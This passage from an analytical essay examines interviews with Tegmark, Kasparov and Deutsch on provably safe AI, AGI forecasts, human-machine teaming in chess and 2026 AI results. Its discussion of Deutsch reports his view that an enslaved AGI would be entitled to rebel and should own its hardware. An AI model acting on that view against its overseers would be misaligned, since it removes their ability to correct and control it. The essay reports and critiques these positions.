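Extracting code from a network is much harder. Tegmark told Hellermark that his group had trained networks on "about 60 different algorithms", and that an automated system had then worked out exactly what they were doing and turned it into Python. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, reports that the system solved 32 of 62 tasks, whereas his account suggests that it succeeded every time. Even the reported figure overstates the system's success, because the 62 tasks exclude any that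 the networks couldn't learn perfectly.

The tasks were small, such as adding two binary numbers or summing the last five numbers in a list. For each one, the method looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read their input step by step and carry a memory forward. The method simplifies the network's weights and then examines the memory. For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded memory states formed four tight clusters, which can represent two bits, here the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. Once the states are distinct, a table can describe everything the network does, and the method searches for a short formula that fits the table. Here it rediscovered ordinary addition with carrying.

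The method failed when the memory was too noisy, or when the network stored a quantity on a continuous scale, as when finding the most frequent number in a list. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, examples of each task and asked for a program. It solved 30 tasks, but not 13 of those that the new method solved. The researchers formally proved only one of the programs correct, the binary adder, and they had to do much of that work by hand.

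### Large models and the meaning of "safe"

The memory of those networks held at most 81 numbers. Large language models have billions of parameters and a different design, the transformer, which has no such loop. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried something less ambitious on models with up to three billion parameters. They had Claude write Python programs that imitate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which other words it draws on when it processes a word. For the largest model, the best programs overlapped with the real attention patterns by 79% on average. When programs replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16% or more, though scores on question-answering tests held up. Some of those heads hardly mattered, since in one model deleting up to about a quarter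 of all heads did no more harm than replacing them. The rest of each model was still a neural network, which a proof about the Python programs wouldn't cover.

The biggest success so far, which needed no extraction, came in October 2026, when Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for them, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). By comparison, human experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. The new guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the software will finish without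 crashing, though it may still give a wrong answer. The libraries are conventional software, so the project proved nothing about neural networks, including Claude.

The other main difficulty is writing down what "safe" means. It is easy to specify that a program mustn't crash, or that nobody can log in without a password, but nobody has a formula for not harming people. Tegmark and Omohundro raised this objection themselves, and replied that work on proofs needn't wait for such a formula, because proofs of simpler properties, for example in cybersecurity, would already make AI much safer. The October proofs support this reply. But it only justifies making a start, and the paper is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". An AI confined to perfectly secure computers could still persuade somebody to do something terrible.

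Their argument that there is no other path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that every statement true in all models has a proof. Because a computer has only finitely many states, they reason, a safety property without a proof must have an exception, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. That doesn't make proof the only practical protection. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, and a system that can be broken in principle can still hold up in practice, as most encryption does.

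Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to build the checks into hardware. Chips would not run programs without a proof, and machines that make DNA would reject unsafe orders. The hardware would enforce safety standards automatically. But somebody still has to define an unsafe order, and the proof holds only if its description of the machine and its surroundings is accurate. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible, because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A wrong assumption about how people will behave seems a more likely problem.

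### How Tegmark's forecasts fared

Tegmark expected 2024 to be remembered as the year of the agents, which would first be software on the internet and later robots. He was about a year early, since the companies Mollick described in 2025 were only starting to use agents. By September 2026, Claude could work on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days with little help.

He also thought people would remember transformers as the "vacuum tubes" of AI, a first technology that worked until engineers found a better one. He expected new designs to need much less data and electricity within a few years. Judging by published designs, this hasn't happened yet. But Tegmark also suggested keeping the transformer and giving it tools, databases and time to think, and he was soon proved right. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last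 Theorem combines a neural network with older, logic-based AI, as Tegmark had hoped.

Hellermark pointed out that models took months to train and were not improving themselves. Tegmark thought it was a mistake to expect a sudden switch. Programmers already used AI to write code, which helped them build better AI, and this loop would need fewer and fewer people. The same had happened in Swedish farming, which once employed nearly everybody and now employs about 1%. Progress would speed up even more once the loop needed nobody, but people would see this coming. To support his argument, he said that the world economy doubles in ever shorter times. That is true over thousands of years, but growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the decades before. The Fermat proof also suggests that people may get little warning, because the Anthropic researcher who set the task got much more than he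 had expected.

Tegmark's own warning sign was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor was harmless, but it frightened physicists because it meant a bomb was only a few years away. Tegmark thought AI had roughly reached this point with GPT-4. Turing had proposed the test in 1950 for a different purpose, to replace the question of whether machines can think, though he did predict a year later that machines would eventually take control. Fermi's colleagues also understood how a chain reaction led to a bomb, but nobody has a comparable theory of how good conversation leads to superintelligence. The bombing of Hiroshima came less than three years after the reactor. The same interval after GPT-4's release in March 2023 ended in late 2025, and people were still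 in charge. Tegmark had only said that there "might" be a few years left, and his advice to prepare doesn't depend on the exact number.

### Puerto Rico and the bias towards humans

Hellermark also asked about a photograph from a conference on AI safety that Tegmark had organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Tegmark said the situation before it was "totally dysfunctional". A small group worried about losing control of AI, but the people building it had never really talked to them, thought they were weirdos and feared for their funding. His invitation showed a man digging his car out of a metre of snow, next to a picture of the hotel beach. He approached the best-known people first and used their names to attract others. The guests included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn of the danger. Tegmark said there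 was plenty of wine to help them get along.

The guests disagreed about how soon AI would overtake people and whether this would end well. But nearly all accepted that it might happen soon, and Tegmark compared their attitude to buying fire insurance. They signed a statement in favour of research on making AI safe, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. Tegmark said AI safety soon stopped being taboo, and concluded that a few people can achieve a lot when everybody else is waiting for someone to act. But he is describing his own success, and the agreement was about research, which required nothing from the companies. In 2023, he and Omohundro cited an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research that year, against $63 billion on cosmetic surgery. By 2024 he was asking for standards, which, unlike the research, would have made companies wait.

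Hellermark asked why Tegmark had "such a strong bias towards humans" over AI models. "Because I am a human," Tegmark answered. He had a one-year-old son, Leo, and felt he should be more loyal to him than to "some random machine". He added that humans had worked out how to build AI and so had a right to influence the future. Machines, he said, should work for people and not the other way round.

Neither reason shows that a machine matters less than a person. Tegmark came closer to showing this elsewhere in the interview, when he said that meaning depends on conscious experience and that one theory of consciousness requires information to flow in loops, which transformers lack. If that theory is right, today's models have no experiences for anyone to be loyal to. But Tegmark thought better designs would probably have loops, as the brain does, and Hellermark didn't ask whether that would change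 Tegmark's answer.

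## Garry Kasparov and David Deutsch on whether machines will match people

In their 2025 interviews, Kasparov and Deutsch both rejected the idea that AGI was close, unlike Tegmark, who thought machines might soon overtake people. Kasparov thinks progress in AI stalls after each leap, and that people will keep a useful role beside the machines. Deutsch is certain that a machine can one day match a person, but he thinks language models are not a step towards that.

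### Kasparov on plateaus and dictators

Hellermark asked Kasparov what Vladimir Putin could do with AI if it equaled Nobel Prize winners within a couple of years and then advanced to AGI and superintelligence. Kasparov didn't accept the premise. According to Sana's transcript, he called it "big talk" and said that in computer science "you have a jump and then quite a long plateau" rather than steady progress. He admitted that he might be behind the times, or might mean something different by AGI.

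Kasparov gave no evidence for the plateau, and his account of chess later in the interview counts against it. He said machines begin as a laughing stock, then beat most players but not the elite, then briefly compete with the best, and finally dominate for good. In chess, the competitive period lasted from the early 1990s to about 2005. Now an engine on a phone can start a three-minute game without one of its knights and still beat the world's top players. Kasparov said the same cycle occurs in any intellectual activity that machines take up. If so, the plateau would have to come before machines reach human level, and he didn't explain why it should.

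Kasparov was more worried about people than machines. Whether or not AGI arrived, he said, "humans have always had a monopoly for evil", and Russia, China and Iran were already using technology invented in free countries to undermine those countries. He had been saying much the same about evil since at least 2020. The remark covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. Tegmark feared that people would lose control of a system, which could happen without ill will from the people or the system.

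Kasparov compared an AI program to an engine and data to its fuel. He said China could win with a worse engine if its fuel was free and unlimited, and that the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, had held Europe back. He thought making rules that competitors ignore was probably useless. He said AI differed from nuclear weapons because developing it didn't require a factory to enrich uranium.

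This argument against safety standards like Tegmark's is only partly right. Anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it easily, but training a leading one takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and the United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. The GDPR also applies to American companies when they handle Europeans' data, and those companies still lead the field. A privacy law is useful even if Beijing ignores it, because it limits what companies and governments can do with people's data, and a human rights campaigner might be expected to welcome those limits.

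### Can a person still help a chess program?

The interview's one real argument began when Hellermark described how chess programs had developed. Early ones relied on computing power, later ones on imitation learning from human games, and the latest on self-play. He thought language models were also moving from imitation to self-play. He said Sana's old argument, that a human with a machine beats a machine alone, no longer held in chess, where a program alone now often beats the best players working with a program. He asked what would happen if knowledge work went the same way.

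Kasparov said this was not "a correct assessment". His example was AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing itself. He said it overrates bishops compared with knights, because the bishop is stronger in most of the positions it has seen. Kasparov couldn't exploit this himself, but he could tell another program where to attack. AlphaZero would have to lose perhaps 100,000 games before it corrected the error, whereas a person would start to adjust after two or three. He concluded that people should leave the main process alone and do the "fine-tuning".

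Kasparov didn't say where either number came from, and the supposed error is hard to confirm because AlphaZero judges whole positions and has no list of piece values. In 2020, DeepMind researchers estimated its average values at 3.33 pawns for a bishop and 3.05 for a knight. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, gave the bishop a similar value of 3.25. DeepMind never released the program, so Kasparov can't test his plan.

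Go offers better support for his argument. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person and also learned by self-play. They found that it misjudged certain encircled groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this mistake and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Further training made KataGo harder to beat this way but didn't protect it from new attacks. Kasparov was right that such programs can have a weakness that a person would quickly learn to avoid, although the researchers needed another program and a great many games to find this one.

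The idea that Sana used to quote comes from "freestyle" chess, in which players may use any program they like. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first big tournament in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method beats both a strong machine alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method. Games in this tournament series were fairly slow, with 60 to 90 minutes a side plus extra seconds for each move, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. That gave a person time to compare several programs' suggestions and rule out lines not worth examining. Tyler Cowen, quoted in Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big...*, thought this still gave human-machine teams the advantage in 2008, but that they were losing it as the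 programs improved.

People kept a role for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes opening research as joint work between player and engine. But the results no longer show much human contribution. In the world championship final that began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws. Hellermark's word "defeat" is therefore too strong for slow chess, where a careful team rarely loses to anyone. Kasparov told him that improving a decision from 98.1% to 98.2% could bring a "phenomenal competitive advantage", but in slow chess that improvement now leads to another draw.

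Other kinds of work may have more room for improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions. These findings mostly support Hellermark's view and match the results for Mollick's consultants, who often made the AI's answers worse. But many of the experiments gave people an AI's advice and let them decide, which is close to what Kasparov would call a bad method. He wanted someone who knows what the machine gets wrong and otherwise doesn't interfere.

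He was also less confident than his repeated use of the word "indispensable" suggests. He said the field for people was "getting narrower and narrower", and thought this made a small contribution more valuable. That may be true for the few who can make one, but, like Huang's picture of a chief executive among brilliant specialists, it has little bearing on everyone else.

### Why Deutsch thinks language models go the other way

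In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, Deutsch says that he writes perhaps twice as fast with language models and that they are going in "a great direction". But he told Hellermark and Söderström that this is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI.

The interviewers didn't ask Deutsch why he thought it was the opposite, but he had explained it with chess in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). No computer can search every continuation of a game, so programmers improved chess engines by increasingly limiting the search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI might decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or to invent a new game. A chess engine can't have such ideas, because its designers made it strong by excluding them. Deutsch therefore thought making an AI better at a fixed task takes it further from general intelligence. He wanted what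 he called a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations. He told Hellermark that this ability evolved so that early humans could learn from each other. An ape can copy simple movements, but someone copying how to make a campfire has to guess what each step is for. For hundreds of thousands of years, people hardly used the ability for anything else. He had already made this argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

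Deutsch believes AGI is possible because any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and he sees the brain as such a computer. In his view, a person, a chess engine and a language model therefore differ only in their programs. But he said in the interview that AGI is the one kind of program "that we don't understand even in principle".

Söderström thought Deutsch was making things too complicated. Language models produce text that many people would take for a person's, and their designers roughly copied the brain's neurons, so he suggested that the simplest explanation was that they do what people do. Deutsch answered that people do many things without creating knowledge. Somebody adding 357 and 753 follows a mindless procedure, whereas a gardener works out what the garden should be while working on it. Söderström's argument is weak, because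 artificial neurons only loosely resemble real ones and different methods can give the same result. But Deutsch didn't name anything a gardener does that a language model could never do, so the interviewers had no way to test his answer.

Hellermark then asked, "What would be a sign?" Deutsch said the sign would be a book or paper, not something in the machine. It would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. He wanted to see this theory more than he wanted to see an AGI, which would be "just a person".

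A theory would certainly help in making a general intelligence, but it can't be necessary, because evolution produced people without one. People also recognise intelligence in each other without a theory. Deutsch himself wrote in 2019 that, like Turing, he expected "we'll know an AGI when we see one", though he added that being able to recognise success wouldn't help anybody achieve it. His 2019 position is easier to defend than what he told Hellermark.

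On 24 September 2025, three weeks after the podcast came out, Deutsch did accept a test based on what a machine does. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was on stage in Berlin and had named *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book. His host, the publisher Mathias Döpfner, surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford (TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*). Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity. GPT-8 would also have to explain how it had done so and "why it decided to work on that" (Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*). Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He said people know each other to be general intelligences by their stories, and that human thinking is mainly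 "about choosing motivations" (The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*).

The concession fits his older view better than it may seem. *The Beginning of Infinity* rejects behavioural tests because, as *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* explains, an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge came from the program rather than its makers. Nobody has a theory of quantum gravity yet, so the makers couldn't have put one into the program. The story is the weaker part of the test, since a model can give a convincing account of its reasoning that doesn't match what it did.

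### An AGI as a person

Deutsch counts anything that can create explanations as a person, so he thinks an AGI would have a person's rights. It would own the computer it ran on and could take a job with the usual employee rights. He thinks treating it as a slave would be "a catastrophic mistake". In a 2012 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that treating AGIs like ordinary programs would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny". In 2019 he added that an enslaved AGI would be entitled to rebel, and that the way to avoid a robot uprising was to give AGIs full rights and raise them as members of an open society.

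Tegmark, who wants machines to work for people, proposes almost the reverse. The two men are partly talking about different things, because Tegmark's superintelligence needn't be a person in Deutsch's sense. If it were one, Deutsch would see Tegmark's proofs that a system will always stay within set limits as a way of chaining somebody up. He also thought such a proof was impossible for an AGI, because nobody can show in advance what it will never think.

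Deutsch's optimism about free AGIs depends on their being like people raised in a decent society. He argues that all thinkers create knowledge in the same basic way, and that people in open societies have no inherent tendency to violence. Neither claim establishes what an AGI would want, because people also have sympathy and a fear of loneliness, which evolution gave them and which a new kind of program might lack.

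### A billion Deutsches

Hellermark's strongest argument for fast progress was that a computer program is easy to copy. He asked whether a billion intelligences at Deutsch's level would be a huge advantage for humanity. "Having two might be an advantage," Deutsch said, but he thought an exact copy of him would add almost nothing. He appealed to the law of comparative advantage, which explains why two people gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything. Each does the work for which they give up the least other work, and they exchange the results. They gain because they differ, so identical people would gain nothing from trade.

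That is correct, but it doesn't answer Hellermark. Suppose a researcher can solve six problems a week in either mathematics or physics, and a colleague can solve six in physics but only two in mathematics. The table shows their combined weekly output.

| Pair | Each spends half the week on each subject | One does only mathematics, the other only physics |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher and an exact copy | 6 mathematics, 6 physics | 6 mathematics, 6 physics |
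| The researcher and the colleague | 4 mathematics, 6 physics | 6 mathematics, 6 physics |

As Deutsch said, the copies gain nothing by specialising, while the researcher and the colleague solve two more problems when they specialise. But the copies solve twelve problems between them, twice as many as the researcher alone, and the researcher and the colleague match that only by dividing up the work. Comparative advantage measures what people gain from trade, but Hellermark was asking how much more they would produce.

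The copies do have to work on different problems. Söderström suggested that two Deutsches would achieve more than one even with the same goal, and Deutsch replied that in parallel "they would be doing the same thing". But somebody could give them different tasks, and their different experiences would then make them less alike. Deutsch's point about a billion AGIs wanting the same dream job is better, but it concerns wages. A billion identical physicists would drive down physicists' pay, which would hurt them but benefit anyone who needs physics done.

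Differences between researchers matter more when they all work on one hard problem. If ten independent researchers each have a 10% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If the ten are copies that all think of the same approaches, that chance may stay close to 10%. A billion copies of Deutsch would share his blind spots, so humanity would still need other people.

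He also had reasons that don't depend on comparative advantage. He argued, as he had in 2019, that an AGI that wanted to copy itself would need another computer, which the copy would then own, and would have to pay for the resources it used. These constraints would limit copying in a society that already recognised AGIs as people, but they wouldn't stop a company that regarded AGIs as its own software from copying them, which it would have a strong reason to do.

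Deutsch's point about experiments is stronger. If an astronomer has to wait three years for data from a satellite, faster thinking won't shorten the wait. Koller said the same about trials for diseases that progress slowly. Deutsch accepted that pure mathematics was different, since somebody who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much of it. But he said an AGI would have no special advantage, because people could use fast computers too. That is true of calculation, but a person with a fast computer still reads and understands at human speed, while everything an AGI does would speed up with its hardware. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that technology could make up for differences in speed and memory, but nobody has built anything that makes a brain run ten times faster.

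### The games and proofs of 2026

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to Kasparov's contrast between a person's two or three games and a machine's 100,000. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Players aren't told the rules or the aim and have to find them out by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) bases the score on how many moves the player needs compared with a typical person who finished the same level. The foundation squares this ratio to penalise trial and error, so a model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 scores 1% for that level.

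In March 2026 the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level with about a fifth more moves than the person would score roughly 70%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their hidden reasoning between moves.

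This is evidence against the plateau Kasparov predicted, at least for the year after his interview. It also weakens his claim that learning programs "will always rely on millions and millions of iterations". AlphaZero could correct a misjudgement only through more training. Astra keeps notes on the objects and rules of a new game as it plays, and works out a compact algebraic notation for them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It still needed enormous amounts of training beforehand, so Kasparov is right about how these models are made. He could also say that the plateau will come after the current jump ends, but that prediction is hard to refute without a date.

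The score counts moves but not the thinking behind them. Willison says Astra's standard run cost $26,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game tried. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of ten people could finish it, so the games aren't easy for everybody. It also believes that developers' models had learned from a lot of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. To prevent this with ARC-AGI-3, it made the private games different from the public ones, but practice on similar games may still account for part of the rise.

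The mathematics of the same autumn is harder to attribute to practice, because nobody had the answers. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its model had worked on about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, along with AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The October work also resembles Hellermark's billion copies, because one model worked on thousands of different problems and its results accumulated without comparative advantage playing a part.

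None of this refutes Deutsch's main claim, because a proof of a known conjecture is not a theory of general intelligence. A conjecture sets a fixed goal, and a computer can check whether a proof reaches it, so finding a proof is the kind of narrow search that he thinks AI does well. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins similarly accepts that computers can discover things in "a closed space" such as mathematics or a game, but thinks science needs a community that can invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. This distinction is less clear than it used to be. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". If Deutsch doesn't count such ideas as creative, he needs to explain what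 would count.

In July 2026, before most of these results, Deutsch led a discussion at Oxford on "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", listed by the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*. The test he accepted from Altman is more useful here than his demand for a theory, because a machine could pass it. The October manuscripts don't pass it, because Altman had asked for a machine that could also explain why it chose the problem, and OpenAI gave the model its problems.
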